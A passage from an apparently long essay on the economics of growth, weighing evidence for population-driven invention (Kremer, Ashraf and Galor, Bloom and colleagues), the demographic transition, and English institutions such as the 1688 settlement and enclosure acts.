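Kremer's ranking could hold even if Tasmania never lost any technology, because mainlanders may have invented the boomerang after the separation. But Tasmania's place below Australia is less certain if we remove fire-making from the list of skills Tasmanians lacked and count canoes in their favour. Without Tasmania and Flinders, three regions remain, and they would be in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

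Vaesen and colleagues also looked for studies that compared population with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, such as a risky environment. They found eight, and only two reported an effect of population. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the negative studies used census counts for groups in close contact with their neighbours, when the relevant number is everyone who shares information. They also pointed to laboratory experiments in which larger groups developed more skill at unfamiliar tasks. The objection about contact is fair, but it means those studies cannot settle the question either way. The experiments show that the mechanism can work among volunteers over a short time, but not that it drove technological change in prehistory.

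### Did technology produce more people?

Ashraf and Galor compared countries to test the other link in the loop, from technology to population. They had population estimates for 147 countries in 1500. After allowing for latitude, access to water and continent, they found that a country with a 1 percent longer history of farming was about 1.1 percent more densely populated. Land that was 1 percent more productive supported 0.6 percent more people. When they used only the differences in farming history predicted from the wild species available for domestication, in the 96 countries with suitable data, the effect of farming history rose to 2.1 percent.

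Income estimates existed for only 31 countries, too few to use the wild-species method. In those countries, a 1 percent longer farming history raised population density by 1.3 percent and income per person by 0.16 percent. The margin of error on the income figure runs from just below zero to about 0.4 percent, so a modest effect remains possible. A separate test compared changes within countries, which removes the influence of any permanent differences between them. Countries whose technology advanced more between 1000 BC and the year 1 became more densely populated over the next thousand years, but hardly richer.

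The population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, whose compilers often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy. Some of the relationship between technology and density may therefore reflect their assumptions. The results are still good evidence that better technology led to more people, but they can't show the reverse, because the wild-species method is designed to exclude any effect of population on technology.

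The advantage in population density from a 1 percent longer farming history fell from 3.5 percent in the year 1 to 2.9 percent in 1000 and 2.1 percent in 1500. If Kremer's loop had operated separately within each country, early farmers would have moved further ahead, since their larger populations would have kept inventing faster. Ashraf and Galor attribute the decline to diminishing returns to the head start from early farming. The spread of ideas from early farmers to late ones would also have reduced the advantage, and Kremer's model assumes that ideas did spread.

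### Refugees, cities and medicines

Modern studies can isolate the effect of population more cleanly, though in economies very unlike those of 1500. After the Second World War, millions of ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe arrived in West Germany. Peters (2022), in *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, puts their number at about 8 million, enough to raise the population by almost 20 percent. Peters compared counties and found that manufacturing employment and income per person rose where more of the arrivals settled, and stayed higher.

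Comparing counties can't show what happened to the whole country, because some counties may have gained at the expense of others. Peters therefore used a model in which people generate ideas that spread locally, which implies that the refugees raised average income by about 12 percent after 25 years. That is roughly 0.6 percent more income for every 1 percent more people. That gain would outweigh the loss from crowding the land if 1 percent more people lowers income by a third of a percent, as Kremer's assumed land exponent of one-third implies, but not if it lowers income by 0.7 percent, as wages after the Black Death suggest.

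The 12 percent figure depends on the model, and the local gains need not have come from invention, since a denser county also has cheaper transport and a wider choice of workers. Two other economists also complained that the measure of local productivity was unclear. Peters explained in 2024 that he preferred output per worker, counting people where they worked.

Turner and Weil (2025), in *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?*, found that an American city with twice the population of another had about 2.2 times as many patents in 1900 and 2.7 times as many in 2010. People in large cities therefore patented more per head, but this may be because inventive people moved there. Using other researchers' estimates of the effect of city size itself, Turner and Weil calculated that if no American city had exceeded one million people after 1900, output in 2010 would have been only 8 percent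 lower. The benefit of concentrating inventors in large cities therefore appears small, but the calculation holds the national population fixed, so it doesn't show what would have happened with fewer Americans.

More people also means more customers, which gives companies a reason to invent. As the American population aged, the markets for some medicines grew and others shrank. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, found that a 1 percent larger potential market for a type of drug brought 4 to 6 percent more new drugs of that type. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* puts the response at only about 0.25 percent. Part of the gap is probably because Acemoglu and Linn counted generic copies, while the lower estimate is for new chemical compounds.

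Neither figure measures how total invention responds to population. A company that moves its chemists from childhood diseases to heart disease creates more heart drugs but fewer drugs for childhood diseases. Extra demand can also discourage some inventors. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* finds that stronger foreign demand led to more patents among French exporters three to five years later, but it also attracted competitors, which made less productive firms innovate less.

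### Why not China or India?

In 1750 China had 225 million people and India 175 million, by Kremer's figures, while England had about 6 million. If more people meant faster invention, it seems odd that England industrialised first.

However, the absence of rising incomes in China doesn't show that invention had stopped there. In a Malthusian economy, progress increases population rather than incomes, and China's population tripled between 1500 and 1800, while Europe's grew 2.2-fold. American crops account for some of China's growth, so it is a poor measure of Chinese invention.

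A common reply is that the relevant population is everyone whose ideas a country can use, not only its own people. England could use ideas from all over Europe, as Belgium does today in Kremer's example. The science writer Matt Ridley argues in Econlib's *Ridley Replies* (2012) that once populations are large, connecting people does more for innovation than adding more people. He thinks Ming China stagnated because people there could not easily travel, meet or move to cities.

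Counting all of Europe reduces China's population advantage in 1750 from almost fortyfold to 1.6-fold, but Europe still had fewer people than either China or India. If ideas crossed Eurasia freely, everyone drew on the same stock, and population can't explain why Europe led. If they didn't, Europe's smaller population should have put it behind. Ridley's answer requires Europeans to have been better connected to one another than the Chinese were, and testing that would require a measure of connection that doesn't use the Industrial Revolution as evidence. More connection may not always be better, either. Derex and Mesoudi conclude in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* that limits on the flow of information can sometimes help innovations accumulate.

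Another possibility is that population affects when an industrial revolution happens somewhere in the world, but not where. Suppose that everyone alive in 1750 had the same chance of starting one. China had 31 percent of the world's people and India 24 percent, so the chance of it starting elsewhere was about 45 percent. Europe's chance was 19 percent. England's was under 1 percent, but the same was true of any other group of 6 million people, and one of them had to be first. On this view, England's lead is hardly evidence against Kremer, but it doesn't support him either, because a single event can't show whether a larger world population would have brought it sooner.

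The remaining reply is that a larger population does not necessarily do more research. Kremer accepts that, over short periods, inventiveness per person may matter more than population size. Latzer, Matsuyama and Parenti reach a similar conclusion about customers in *Reconsidering the Market Size Effect in Innovation and Growth*. In their theoretical model, when two markets are equally large, the one with fewer, richer buyers can produce more innovation. This reply accounts for China and India most easily, but only because population no longer predicts which country will lead. We would then have to explain why a smaller population did more research.

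### Which claim survives?

Most of this evidence fits the modest claim that more people lead to more invention when other things are equal. The isolated regions and the German refugees both support it, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the effect for a pre-industrial society. The effect may have been too weak to outweigh the shortage of land.

The evidence does not show that a large population was enough by itself. But we can't use China and India to refute Kremer's view that poor institutions only delay an industrial revolution, because European industry changed the world before anyone could see whether either country would have industrialized on its own.

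The weakest claim is that population determined when the Industrial Revolution happened. To explain why China and India did not lead, Kremer has to let inventiveness differ between societies. But in his model, halving inventiveness doubles the wait for the Industrial Revolution, so a twofold difference, starting from the population of 10,000 BC, would have shifted the date by thousands of years.

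## Why did growth level off near 2 percent instead of accelerating further?

Growth has not kept accelerating as population has risen, although in Kremer's simple loop it would have. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) puts growth in US income per person at around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, a period that included electrification, computers and waves of automation. Whether AI could restart the acceleration depends on why it stopped.

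Growth leveled off partly because people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. The other reason, which economists dispute, is that new ideas became harder to find, so a fast-growing research effort only kept growth steady.

### The demographic transition

In pre-industrial societies, births and deaths often both exceeded 40 per 1,000 people a year, and population grew only by the small difference between them. Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997, final version 2000) cites an estimate that world population grew by 0.064 percent a year between AD 1 and 1750.

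Death rates fell before birth rates did. By Galor and Weil's figures, life expectancy at birth rose by seven years in England and by fifteen in France in the century after the 1740s, reaching 40 in both countries. Better nutrition accounted for most of the French gain. Births rose at first, mainly because more people could afford to marry. Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. In England, annual births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

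Population growth therefore absorbed a shrinking share of output growth. In Western Europe, that share was about two-thirds from 1500 to 1820, 40 percent from 1820 to 1870, and 20 percent from 1929 to 1990.

Poorer countries went through the transition later and faster. They imported medicines and public health methods, so deaths fell while families were still large, and their populations grew faster than Europe's ever had. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 percent.

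This helps explain why growth seems to have stopped accelerating at two different dates. American income per person has grown at a steady rate since about the 1870s, when birth rates in the richest countries were starting to fall. Total world output kept accelerating until about 1960, partly because population growth in poorer countries was still speeding up.

### Why parents chose smaller families

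Kremer assumed that population growth falls once people become rich. Galor and Weil instead derive it from the choices parents make.

In their model, each adult divides a fixed amount of time between work and children. Parents first work enough to cover their own subsistence. They spend the remaining time on children, up to a fixed share, and work for the rest. The number of children is then

children per parent = share of time spent on children / (basic time per child + schooling time per child)

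As in Ashraf and Galor's version, one child per parent keeps the population steady. Suppose subsistence requires 80 units of grain, parents spend at most 30 percent of their time on children, and raising a child without schooling takes 15 percent.

| Income from working full time | Time spent on children | Time each child takes | Children per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 15% | 15% | 1 |
| 100 | 20% | 15% | 1.3 |
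| 114 | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| 200 | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| 200, some schooling | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 200, more schooling | 30% | 30% | 1 |

Up to an income of about 114, richer parents have more children, as in any Malthusian economy. Above that, higher income doesn't change how many children they have, because an hour spent on a child also costs more in lost wages. Families shrink only if parents decide to give each child more schooling.

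Parents choose to school their children when technology is changing quickly, an idea Galor and Weil take from the economist Theodore Schultz. On a farm where methods never change, children can learn everything they need by watching their parents. When methods keep changing, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and children benefit from being able to judge new methods. In the model, parents give their children no schooling until technical progress passes a certain speed.

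Progress depends on the size of the population and how educated it is. While the population is small, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile, and population growth absorbs the extra output. But as the population grows, progress gradually speeds up. Once it is fast enough, parents begin to educate their children, who invent faster than their parents did, and this makes schooling even more valuable.

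At first, population growth also rises, because many families are still poor enough to respond to higher income by having more children. Eventually most are no longer that poor, schooling keeps increasing, and families become smaller. Incomes can then rise much faster than before, because population growth no longer absorbs most of the gains.

At medium population sizes, the model has two stable outcomes: a poor society without schooling and a rich, educated one. Galor and Weil note that a shock could push a society from the first to the second, though they don't explore the possibility. Growth would appear to jump after such a shock.

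### Does the evidence fit?

English schooling and family size changed roughly as the model predicts. People born in England and Wales in 1801–05 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Galor and Weil also cite a study of India's Green Revolution, when new crop varieties raised the return to schooling and more children enrolled.

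Other researchers have tested whether parents trade off having more children against educating each child more. Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann found such a trade-off across Prussian counties in 1849, before Prussian fertility fell. Marc Klemp and Jacob Weisdorf used English family records to compare couples by how soon after marriage they had their first child, which depends largely on biological luck. Children of the less fertile couples were more likely to become literate and enter skilled work.

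Neither result shows that faster technical change caused parents to choose schooling, and evidence from early British industry fits that claim poorly. Alexandra de Pleijt, Alessandro Nuvolari and Weisdorf found that English counties with more steam engines in 1800 had more skilled workers, but that the engines tended to reduce primary schooling. Galor and Weil concede that parts of the Industrial Revolution favoured unskilled labour, but argue that any rapid technical change makes education more useful for a while, whatever skills the new machines eventually need. Still, average schooling was 2.3 years, so formal education can't have contributed much to the first decades of British industry, and the model fits the later nineteenth century better.

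France is harder to explain with the model. French families began having fewer children in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before English families did, although France was poorer and less industrial. Historians have suggested causes that the model leaves out, including inheritance laws that divided land among all the children, and the declining influence of the Catholic Church. So a country could go through the transition without first having rapid technical progress.

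German fertility peaked only four years after English fertility, even though Germans were much poorer. That counts against theories in which families shrink once income reaches a certain level. It suggests a cause that spread easily across borders, as both new technology and new attitudes to family size could have.

Smaller families may not have been necessary for the escape from stagnation. Galor and Weil point out that imported food and emigration to the Americas relieved the pressure on European land while families were still large. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates imply that English workers would eventually have become much richer even without smaller families.

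The model also doesn't explain the 2 percent rate. In the model, technical progress settles at a constant speed only if the population is constant, and it keeps accelerating as long as the population grows. The American and world populations both grew enormously over those 150 years, so something must have offset the effect of having more people.

### More researchers, the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which the American Economic Review published in 2020, start from a simple equation:

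growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, twice as many researchers would produce twice the growth rate. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" checks this for the United States by dividing the growth of total factor productivity in each decade by an "effective" number of researchers. That number is national spending on research, software and other creative work divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If the country spends $10 billion and such a man earns $100,000, it has 100,000 effective researchers, although some of the spending may go to laboratory equipment rather than people.

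Measured this way, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has declined somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant. Effort has doubled only about every 16 years, which fits the slight decline in growth.

The national figure could be misleading, because a richer economy makes more kinds of products. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) gives the example of people who eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers too. A better way to make pizza may not improve hamburgers. If research spreads over more and more products, the number of researchers per product and each researcher's productivity could both stay the same.

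Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity within particular industries. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity also fell in most of their other cases.

| What research improved | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | Diminishing returns, β |
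|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (two measures) | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 (two measures) | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21 or never | 2.5 or −0.9 |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | not estimated |
| Sales of listed companies, three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

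Exceptions include cancer research, which became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then less, and cotton research, which by one measure never got harder.

The last column measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves:

growth rate of technology = constant × researchers / A^β

For the whole economy, β is 3.4, so when technology doubles, the next 1 percent improvement takes about ten times as much research. The 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the contribution of ideas is roughly the inverse of this kind of estimate. For chips, β is only 0.2, so when density doubles, the next 1 percent takes about 15 percent more research. Research productivity in chips has still fallen a long way because density has doubled more than 20 times.

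Ideas might therefore have become harder to find at about the rate needed to offset the growth in research. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, found some independent support for this: inventors were getting their first patents at an older age and working in larger teams, which is what we would expect if each generation had more to learn before it could contribute.

### What the measure might miss

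Bloom and colleagues infer the output of ideas from growth rather than observing it directly, so anything else that lowers growth looks like a decline in research productivity.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separate ideas from growth by counting the patents of American private-sector firms from 1977 to 2021. They found that firms were getting more patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research. When a firm increased its research spending by 1 percent, its patents rose by 0.26 percent at the start of the period and 0.48 percent towards the end. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken.

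Growth from all other sources did weaken, especially after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may have become better at stopping rivals from using their ideas. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) report in *The rising returns to R&D* that the gains from research have also risen, but that each firm's inventions make its rivals' technology obsolete sooner. So a company can be good at research while the economy gains little from it.

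Patent counts also have a serious weakness, because they treat a 1 percent improvement the same as a 0.1 percent improvement. If a typical invention adds a fixed amount to output, firms could get more patents per dollar every year even as percentage growth became harder to achieve. Fort and colleagues also weight patents by later citations and count breakthroughs separately, with similar results, but neither method measures how much an invention raised productivity.

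Their criticism applies less to the industry studies. Looser competition rules or weaker spillovers might explain low national productivity growth, but they don't explain why doubling the transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many people as it used to. However, the blog Nintil points out that including Intel makes the decline in research productivity much steeper, so part of the decline may reflect Intel's research getting worse.

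As research expands, it may also draw in people who are less suited to it, which lowers the average ability of researchers. Fort and colleagues cite a model by Ekerdt and Wu in which this causes a temporary decline in measured research productivity. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that established companies now do more research simply to defend their position.

The Foundation for American Innovation favours an account by the economist Thomas Philippon, in which productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Percentage growth then falls as the economy gets richer, even if inventors are as good as ever. But this doesn't explain why the yearly gain hasn't grown when there are so many more researchers. Jones points out that with β around 3, even improvements of a fixed size have become harder to make.

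### From steady growth to stagnation

In Jones's semi-endogenous growth model, steady growth needs an ever-larger number of researchers. With land left out, the long-run relationship is

growth of income per person = (λσ / β) × growth of population

Here λ again adjusts for duplicated research, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. If both are 1 and β is 3, population growth of 1 percent a year supports income growth of only a third of a percent.

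American growth has been about six times that. Jones attributes only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from more schooling, better use of people's talents, and a rising share of the world's people doing research. None of these can continue indefinitely. The share of people doing research can't exceed 100 percent. Someone with 20 years of education may be far more productive than someone with ten, but once every generation gets 20 years, schooling no longer makes each generation more productive than the last.

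| Yearly growth of research effort | Long-run growth of technology, with β at 3 |
|---|---|
| 4.3%, as in the US since the 1930s | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.33% |
| 0 | Falls towards zero, though technology keeps improving |
| −1% | Stops completely |

The slowdown would not take long. Jones's formula implies that if technology were growing at 1.3 percent a year and growth in research effort suddenly dropped to 1 percent, technology growth would fall halfway to its new rate in about 23 years.

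The last row of the table may be the most relevant. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) uses United Nations figures from 2019 that put the average number of children per woman at 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to hold steady, and fertility in all four countries has fallen since.

Suppose that everyone contributes ideas, technology is now growing by 1 percent a year, and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year forever. All the research that people will ever do then adds up to only 100 years of work at today's level. If ideas don't get harder to find, that research makes people 2.7 times as rich as they are now. If ideas get harder to find as Bloom and colleagues estimate, it makes them only 60 to 90 percent richer. Incomes then stay at that level while the population keeps shrinking,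 an outcome that Jones calls the Empty Planet.

This forecast is for all idea-producing countries together, so falling fertility in one of them matters less than it seems. Jones also thinks talented people in China and India, and women who would once have been kept out of science, could sustain growth for some time.

The same formula suggests that growth would have levelled off even if families had stayed large. In Kremer's simplest model, growth can accelerate forever because population can grow at any speed. But even the fastest-growing human communities have managed only about 4 percent a year. With β at 3, that rate would support technology growth of about 1.3 percent a year. Human biology therefore already limited growth, and smaller families lowered the limit. This biological limit would not apply to AI systems that did the work of researchers.

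This explanation doesn't account for how steady American growth has been. Schooling, the use of talent and the share of people in research each rose at its own pace, and nothing in Jones's model makes their combined effects produce growth of about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. The steadiness might be a coincidence, or something outside the model might limit how quickly an economy can improve. If there is such a limit, adding researchers has never determined the pace of growth.

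The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a large enough increase in the number of researchers, human or artificial, would bring back rapid growth. It says a larger supply of ideas would add much less if firms are finding plenty of them and the economy is failing to use them.

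## Did institutions and attitudes to knowledge start the takeoff?

An economy can have many inventive people and still gain little from them if inventors earn nothing from their work or their methods are lost when they die. Many economic historians think this was normal for most of history, and that growth began in England because its laws, politics and attitudes to knowledge changed. This might also explain why growth began in a country with such a small share of the world's population.

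### How much Jones's model leaves to institutions

Jones's 2001 model is about people and ideas, but it gives the largest role to how well societies reward invention. To make his simulated population match the historical figures exactly, Jones has to choose a separate innovation share for each period, and these shares rise over time.

The number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between the first period, which starts in 25,000 BC, and the twentieth century. The rising innovation share multiplies it by about 245, population growth by 108, and the larger stock of earlier ideas by 4. The first two factors are already adjusted for duplicated work. At Jones's value of 0.75 for λ, they correspond to increases of about 1,500-fold in the innovation share and about 500-fold in population.

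In his simulation, keeping the share at its nineteenth-century level delays the Industrial Revolution by more than 300 years. It doesn't prevent it, because more people still produce more ideas, which in turn support more people.

However, nobody knows what share of output went to inventors in the Stone Age, so Jones infers it as a residual. He works out how many ideas people must have had to support the recorded population, removes what the number of people and the stock of earlier ideas can explain, and attributes the rest to the share of output that went to inventors. The residual depends heavily on λ and φ, the exponents for duplicated work and for help from earlier ideas. The table shows the residual for other values of these exponents.

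| Assumption | From population | From earlier ideas | Left for the innovation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's values (λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5) | 108 | 4 | 245 |
| No duplicated work (λ = 1) | 510 | 4 | about 50 |
| Earlier ideas help more (φ = 1) | 108 | 17 | about 60 |
| Both changes, as in Kremer's simple loop | 510 | 17 | about 13 |

With Kremer's exponents, population contributes far more than the innovation share does.

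The residual also seems too large to reflect only rewards for invention. If inventors receive 5 percent of output today, a 1,500-fold rise implies that they received about 0.003 percent in the first period. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, that is about four minutes. People who made their own tools surely spent longer than that trying to improve them. The rest of the residual may come from techniques that people forgot or never shared, from errors in the ancient population figures, or from the falling importance of land, which Jones's model holds fixed. His result is therefore consistent with institutions having mattered, but it can't show that they did.

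### Did 1688 make property safe?

In 1688 a group of English aristocrats invited William of Orange, the Dutch head of state, to invade. King James II fled, and Parliament gained control over taxation and lawmaking. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that this Glorious Revolution encouraged investment by making property secure.

The argument starts with loans to the king, who can refuse to repay them. He will usually repay if he hopes to borrow again, but if he is losing a war, he may care little about future loans. Lenders can rely on his promise only if somebody has the power to enforce it.

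Before 1688, lenders could not rely on the English Crown to repay its loans on time. The Stuart kings sold Crown land to cover their expenses and demanded loans under threat. In 1604–05 James I borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and in December 1609 he still owed £20,363 of it. After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent money. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now trusted the government to repay.

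This is weaker evidence that farmers and manufacturers had feared for their property before the revolution. England also went to war with France soon afterwards, so the government needed to borrow far more.

Clark tested the broader claim using land. If buyers had feared confiscation before 1688, they would have paid less for land relative to its rent, so the return on land would have been high and then fallen afterwards. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, a survey that includes much of the criticism of North and Weingast, reports that the return stayed stable through both the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. In the Dutch province of Zeeland, by contrast, rents fluctuated in wartime. Access to credit didn't consistently improve around 1688 either. It sometimes improved earlier and sometimes only decades later.

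Koyama thinks the Glorious Revolution's main achievement was peace. England's elites had fought for generations over religion, foreign policy and the powers of the Crown, and after 1688 a stable coalition largely agreed on all three. Peace would have protected any growth already under way, but it doesn't explain where new techniques came from.

### Property rights that were too strong

Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood take almost the opposite view in *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* (Works in Progress, 2026). They argue that overly rigid property rights held back growth, and that Parliament's achievement after 1688 was to loosen them.

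Many farmers held narrow strips scattered across shared fields. To plant turnips or clover, which restored the soil without leaving it idle for a year, a farmer needed nearly all the neighbours to agree. A single landowner could also block the division of common land into separate farms, known as enclosure. On large estates, legal settlements prevented the current owner from selling or mortgaging land, to protect heirs who might not yet have been born. One man inherited an estate in 1762, aged eleven, without the right to cut its timber. After 67 years nobody had cut any, and nearly all the old trees had rotted.

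Until 1688, kings often dismissed Parliament before it could finish its business. Afterwards it met every year, and the number of acts it passed per session rose from about 25 to between 50 and 75, and eventually to 200. Between 1689 and 1830 it passed 3,233 acts that each changed the rules for a single estate. It also passed nearly all of the 3,682 enclosure acts that date from 1600 to 1815. Other acts let local trusts improve roads and charge tolls. The inflation-adjusted cost of moving a ton of goods one mile by road fell from 1.2 shillings in 1700 to 0.7 in 1800.

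This account fits Clark's evidence better than North and Weingast's does, because we wouldn't expect the return on land to change in 1688 if owners had never been very afraid of confiscation. It also identifies particular investments that the old rules prevented. But the number of acts doesn't show how much they added to output, and some of the important changes came late. By the 1740s Parliament had begun to accept enclosures with the support of 90 percent of the affected landowners, and it lowered the requirement to 75 percent later in the century.

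### Growth that began before the reforms

Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity growth began around 1600, which is hard to reconcile with either account. At the rate they estimate, productivity had risen by about a fifth by 1688. Dimitruk and Southwood credit the 1688 revolution with a fall in the share of workers in farming, from 50 percent in 1600 to 30 percent in 1800. But a study that Bouscasse and colleagues cite finds that this fall also began around 1600.

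North and Weingast accept that the English economy was already expanding before the revolution of 1688, but argue that it could not have kept developing without limits on the Crown. This is a reasonable reply, since so many earlier periods of growth had ended. If they are right, the revolution helps explain why growth lasted, but we still need another explanation for why it began.

Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates also limit how much the reforms can have added before 1800. The estimates include the benefits of enclosure in productivity growth, so enclosure, better roads and new inventions together raised productivity by only about a quarter between 1690 and 1800. The model allows for only one change in the growth rate before the Industrial Revolution, so it can't show whether 1688 made a modest difference of its own.

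Earlier institutions could still have started growth. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, the spread of printing and literacy, and the expansion of foreign trade. In the 1530s, for example, Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, and the Crown sold most of their land. Koyama describes how this created a large group of landowners with a stake in preventing a return to Catholicism. All these changes happened early enough, but so much changed in the sixteenth century that we can't tell from the timing alone which of them mattered.

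### Why earlier bursts of invention died out

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, puts more weight on what people knew. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), he asks why growth before the Industrial Revolution was so slow and so easily reversed.

Early growth did not last, partly because populations grew. Most of the growth also came from trade and specialisation, which add little more once each region makes what it makes best. In addition, wealth attracted people who wanted to seize it. In the sixteenth century, Spanish soldiers and heavy taxes devastated the prosperous southern Netherlands. Growth lasted longer in the Dutch Republic to the north, but war debts, its neighbours' trade policies and its own privileged groups eventually ended it.

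Mokyr thinks economists have paid too little attention to a simpler reason, which is that people did not know why their techniques worked. He describes a world of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science". A potter who discovers by accident that one clay survives the kiln better than another can keep using the better one. But if he doesn't know what makes it better, he can't predict which other clays are worth trying, and progress stops until the next lucky accident.

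Water power improved slowly for nearly two thousand years, then rapidly in the eighteenth century once engineers began to use mathematics and careful experiments. Craftsmen also helped scientists by building more accurate instruments, which led to discoveries that other craftsmen could use. Mokyr considers this exchange self-reinforcing.

He attributes Europe's lead partly to a competitive market for ideas. Scholars in different countries read one another's books and exchanged letters, while Europe's rulers were too divided to suppress an idea everywhere. After the Catholic Church banned Galileo's work, for example, a printer in the Dutch city of Leiden published his last major book in 1638. Scholars won reputations and patrons by persuading their peers, which made it harder for old authorities to go unchallenged.

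Mokyr acknowledges that science helped some industries much more than others. The railway engineer George Stephenson had little formal training, and the new textile machines mostly used principles that Archimedes would have understood. Textiles are a large exception because cotton was the fastest-growing major industry. Science may therefore better explain why invention continued through the nineteenth century than why it took off in the eighteenth. The market for ideas also included Italy, where growth had stalled, so it helps explain why Europe overtook China but not why England overtook Italy.

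### How craftsmen passed on their skills

Boys learned a trade by working beside someone who knew it, and most technical knowledge was never in books, so the spread of better methods depended on who taught whom. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) models a Malthusian economy in which each apprentice learns from one or more masters and adopts the best technique he sees.

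A master may be tempted to take an apprentice's labour and teach him little, so parents will send their sons to learn from other people only if somebody can enforce the agreement. The model compares four ways of enforcing it.

| System | Who enforces the agreement | Whom an apprentice can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Nobody outside the household | His own parent |
| Clan | Relatives, through trust and reputation | Relatives who had similar training |
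| Guild | An association of masters in the trade | Any master, though the guild limits places |
| Market | Courts | Any master, without guild limits |

A second master is worth less in a clan than in a guild, because he probably learned from the same person as the first. In the guild and market systems, knowledge grows in each generation by a factor of m + ν, where m is the average number of masters per apprentice and ν is the contribution of new ideas. Suppose that m is 1.1 and nobody invents anything. Knowledge then grows by 10 percent per generation, which, with the values in the paper, raises a craftsman's productivity by about 5 percent. In a clan system without new ideas, there is no growth at all. (The guild and market systems can keep growing without inventions only because the model assumes that some master always knows a still better technique, which could not be true forever.)

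de la Croix and colleagues argue that clans organised training in China, India and the Middle East, while Western Europe moved from families to guilds and then towards markets. European masters and apprentices were much less likely to be related than those elsewhere, and many newly trained craftsmen travelled from town to town for work, taking their methods with them.

Guilds also kept prices high by limiting how many people could learn a trade. In the model, clans do better than guilds if guilds restrict entry too much. Palladium's *Institutional Reforms Built the British Empire* (2022) attributes English growth partly to the decline of guilds. Both claims can be true, because guilds could spread knowledge better than clans and still be worse than an open market. English guilds were weaker than most guilds on the continent.

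Each system in the model settles into growth at a constant rate, with constant income per person. A society that replaced clans with guilds might therefore grow faster, but its growth would not keep accelerating.

### Did growth improve institutions in return?

Institutions could make growth accelerate on their own only if growth improved them and better institutions then produced more growth. In England, trade may have enriched merchants and landowners, who used their wealth and influence to change the rules in ways that encouraged more trade and investment.

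There is some evidence that economic growth changed institutions. The economists Joel Mokyr and John Nye, quoted in Palladium, describe a political regime that shared the gains from the new economy between large landowners and rising businessmen, giving both a reason to support it. An earlier version of the paper by Bouscasse and colleagues suggests that economic change helped cause the political reforms of the seventeenth century. Richardson and Bogart (2008), in *Institutional Adaptability and Economic Development*, find that Parliament passed more acts to reorganise property when demand for such acts increased. De la Croix and colleagues add that new ways of organising training may be cheaper to set up in denser populations. If so, population growth could speed up invention by improving institutions as well as by adding inventors.

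The evidence that the new rules then sped up growth is weaker. This kind of feedback loop would also eventually end, since Parliament could enclose each field only once. Likewise, if the innovation share is 5 percent of output now, it can rise at most 20-fold. With Jones's exponent, that would multiply the production of ideas by about nine, compared with the 245-fold contribution he infers for the past.

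Growth can also make institutions worse. People who got rich from earlier changes often have a reason to block new ones, as privileged groups in the Dutch Republic did. In Britain, the groups able to veto change lost much of their power before the Industrial Revolution, which *Foreigner kings as local kingmakers* (Yamada 2023) describes as unusual. If Britain was an exception, we can't assume that growth generally strengthens supporters of innovation.

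A one-time change in institutions could still have caused lasting acceleration by making Kremer's loop strong enough to overcome the shortage of land. With Jones's other values, a Malthusian economy accelerates only if φ is above −1.25. If the exchange between science and craft raised φ past that point, population growth would have begun to speed up invention. However, Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the modern United States imply that φ is now about −2, so it would have had to fall again since then.

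## Does AI turn labour into something the economy can produce?

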